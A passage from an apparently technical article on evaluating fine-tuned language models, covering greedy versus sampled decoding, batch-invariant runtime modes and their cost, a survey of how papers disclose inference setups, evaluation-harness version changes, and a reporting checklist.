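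The disagreement is partly about which models and tasks to consider. Masoudian and colleagues tested their small models mostly on multiple-choice questions and short answers, not on mathematical reasoning, code or very long outputs, where a model has more chances to get stuck in a loop. Their recommendation also concerns differences between runtimes, whereas measuring a fine-tuning gain means comparing two models that may react differently to greedy decoding. If the baseline falls into loops and the fine-tuned model doesn't, greedy decoding will make the gain look larger than sampling would.

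Greedy decoding is a good way to look for faults in a runtime. To measure the gain of a model that reasons at length, it is better to sample several answers per question at a temperature that suits both models, and to report the greedy result separately if users will run the model with greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee repeatable answers either. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same prompt repeatedly on an H100 GPU, one request at a time, and got different outputs. Turning off cuDNN, an optional attention library, made the outputs identical.

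Sampling can be repeatable. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the runtime's deterministic mode uses a fixed sampling seed of 42 by default, and an evaluator can supply other seeds to get varied but reproducible answers. But using the same seed for two models doesn't make their answers comparable token by token, because their probabilities differ.

### How often do papers disclose their setup?

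Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers accepted at five major machine learning and language processing conferences from 2023 to 2025. They filtered the papers by keyword, then used a language model to identify 9,018 that ran open-weight text models.

Of these papers, 2,257 had no link to code, and only 820 of those (36 percent) named the runtime. The other 6,761 papers linked to code or a project page, and 6,098 of these links were to GitHub repositories. Of those repositories, 460 had been deleted, were empty or contained only documentation. Pape and colleagues found a file specifying dependencies or an environment in 3,860 of the remaining 5,638 (68 percent), or 63 percent of all the GitHub links.

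These figures probably overstate how many experiments a reader could reconstruct. The survey counted a repository if it contained any file from a long list, including general build files such as makefiles, which may not name the runtime or fix its version. The language model was also instructed to count a phrase such as "the standard HuggingFace implementation" as naming Transformers. Even a paper that names its runtime may leave out the version, chat template and decoding settings.

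The automated method can also miss disclosures. Pape and colleagues didn't check for environment files behind 663 links that didn't lead to a GitHub repository, and their software couldn't extract some links from PDFs. They checked 50 papers by hand at each stage, and their labels matched the language model's for 88 percent of papers on relevance, 96 percent on code links and 94 percent on runtimes. With only 50 papers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the relevance figure is roughly 76 to 94 percent. The language model sometimes missed relevant papers that used little-known models or mentioned their experiments only in an appendix. It also misclassified some low-level libraries as runtimes, which would make the 36 percent slightly too high.

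Some of the 9,018 papers may describe models run through a hosted service rather than on the researchers' own hardware, because the instructions also accepted open-weight models accessed that way. For such services, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model name, the date and all request settings. If a router chooses between providers, authors should also record which one handled each request. A provider can change its software at any time, so it may be impossible to repeat the evaluation exactly.

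### Keeping the two paths the same

A developer can prevent many differences unrelated to fine-tuning by exporting both models the same way. If the fine-tuned model is merged, converted to GGUF and quantized, the baseline should go through the same converter and quantizer, even if its publisher offers a ready-made GGUF file. The developer can test the process by running an untrained adapter through all of it. The product of LoRA's two matrices is normally zero before training, so the exported model should score the same as the exported baseline, apart from rounding noise.

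Pinning a version means recording the exact release of a program or model file and using it for every run. A commit history hosted by Palo Alto Networks lists at least three corrections to the chat template of a released Gemma 4 model by July 2026, including changes to how it handles tool calls and preserves reasoning. A developer who downloaded the baseline before a correction and fine-tuned a copy downloaded after it could end up with two templates under the same model name.

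Evaluation programs change too. In the release notes for version 0.4.12 of *lm-evaluation-harness*, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) list several corrections that could affect scores:

- In MMLU-Pro, the answers to the worked examples had appeared in the user's turn when the evaluator applied a chat template.
- In GPQA, a text-cleaning rule had removed bracketed expressions from the answers.
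- The program now refuses to combine a model's thinking mode with scoring based on option probabilities. Earlier versions accepted this combination and failed without an error message.

A baseline score from an older version of the evaluation harness may not be comparable with a new fine-tuned score, even if the task name and command are the same. EleutherAI's project page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, explains how to set the exact model revision and numerical type. It describes Transformers as the reference implementation and provides a script to check vLLM's results against it. A preview of version 0.5 adds named prompt formats, so an evaluator can request `arc_easy@cloze` and show the scoring method in the task name.

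Developers should store the chat template with the weights and save the token IDs of a few complete prompts, since a runtime may ignore the stored template. They should list every decoding setting, even those left at the default. The settings include temperature, top-p, top-k, repetition penalty, output limit, stop tokens and whether thinking is on.

Publishing the result for each question lets other people run paired tests. If the full outputs are published too, they can also try another extraction rule. The tools for this are improving. Version 0.4.12 of the harness added a logger that records individual samples, and the preview of version 0.5 saves a separate score for each repeated answer.

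### What deterministic modes cost

A runtime is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of which other requests are in its batch. vLLM and SGLang both offer a batch-invariant mode, which is off by default. SGLang's version, announced in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), builds on the operations that Thinking Machines rewrote.

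As of late 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes batch-invariant mode as a beta feature. The mode works on NVIDIA processors from about the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The tested models include many small ones, such as Qwen3-0.6B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B, but the only Gemma model is Gemma 2 2B. Other models may work, but an evaluator should check them first. Even in this mode, vLLM's *Reproducibility* guarantees repeatable results only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

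The mode also makes vLLM sum part of an unmerged LoRA adapter's calculation in eight fixed blocks, instead of in whatever order the parallel additions finish. Without this mode, a fine-tuned model with an unmerged adapter can have a source of variation that its baseline lacks.

Deterministic modes can be much slower because they always use one conservative method for each operation, whereas a runtime normally chooses the fastest method for the current batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the time per output token for a 30-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100 processors. Depending on the workload, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long.

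Two research systems reduce this slowdown. Detent keeps many of the faster methods but fixes the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch, and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard modes. BlockLock, by Qi and colleagues, pads prompts to a fixed width and keeps the batch size constant. It ran 2.15 to 2.22 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode for the same work, but its guarantee holds only while the batch size stays the same.

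Deterministic modes have only a modest benefit for most fine-tuning evaluations. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on standard SGLang, the answers to 33 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions changed. Even if every change switched an answer between right and wrong, the score would typically move by about √33, or six questions (0.4 points). An evaluator confirming a five-point gain would do better to use the extra computing time for more questions or repeated answers. Deterministic modes are more useful for tracing a fault, because any change in the output must then come from something the evaluator changed, but they don't make two runtimes produce the same output.

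### A disclosed version mismatch

Sometimes a developer can't run both models on the same software, as Toksöz (2026) describes in *Fine-Tuning Gemma 4 Edge Models for MATLAB Signal-Processing Code*. Toksöz used 66 checked examples to train adapters on a laptop for two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. Each model, running in 8-bit form in Intel's OpenVINO runtime, then wrote 66 programs for new versions of the same 11 tasks. E2B's passing programs rose from 18 to 37 with either of two adapters, and E4B's rose from 32 to 47.

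The E4B baseline failed to run in OpenVINO 2026.4.1 because the graphics processor ran out of resources, so Toksöz ran all 66 of its tests in a preliminary build of version 2026.5, along with 16 of the E2B baseline's tests. All the adapter tests used 2026.4.1. The E4B result therefore compares a baseline and an adapter run in different versions of OpenVINO, and Toksöz marks the version beside each score in the results table.

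Toksöz gives several reasons for not repeating all the adapter tests. Both versions used the same weights, template and sampling settings, and the adapter ran at about the same speed in each. One adapter test passed again when repeated in the newer version. Toksöz sees no sign of a version effect large enough to change the conclusions, but says a smaller one is possible.

The disclosure lets readers check how much the mismatch could matter. The E2B baseline passed only one of its 16 tests in the newer version. Even if it had passed all 16, it would have reached 33, below the adapters' 37, so the version change can't have reversed the E2B gain. We can't set the same limit for E4B, because its whole baseline came from the newer version. A gain of 15 passes is probably too large for a version change to explain, but one repeated test and equal speed are weak evidence. Repeating all 66 adapter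 tests would have taken about two hours at the reported 106 seconds each and produced a matched comparison.

The sampling settings were also chosen with unequal effort. E2B's temperature of 0.9 came from an earlier search on other MATLAB tasks, while E4B's 0.8 was the value Toksöz had used before. This affects the comparison between the adapted E2B and the larger E4B baseline, though E2B's lead of 37 to 32 was not significant anyway. Comparisons between a baseline and its own adapter are unaffected because both used the same settings.

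### A reporting checklist

| What to do | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| State whether the gain describes identical settings, each model's best settings or the deployment setup | Presenting better packaging as better training |
| Export both models through the same merge, conversion and quantization steps | Counting a conversion loss as an effect of training |
| Record the hardware and the exact versions of the model files, runtime and evaluation program | Comparing scores from before and after a template or scoring correction |
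| Store the chat template and the token IDs of sample prompts | Overlooking a replaced template or a duplicate BOS token |
| Write out all decoding settings, including the output limit and repetition penalty | Letting hidden defaults favour one model |
| Choose settings on separate questions, with the same number of trials for each model | Creating a gain by searching longer for one model |
| Count empty, cut-off, unreadable and rejected answers for each model | Mistaking a software failure for a lack of ability |
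| Publish outputs and scores for every question, with a paired confidence interval | Mistaking chance or an extraction fault for a gain |
| Mark any exception beside the score it affects | Passing off a crossed comparison as a matched one |
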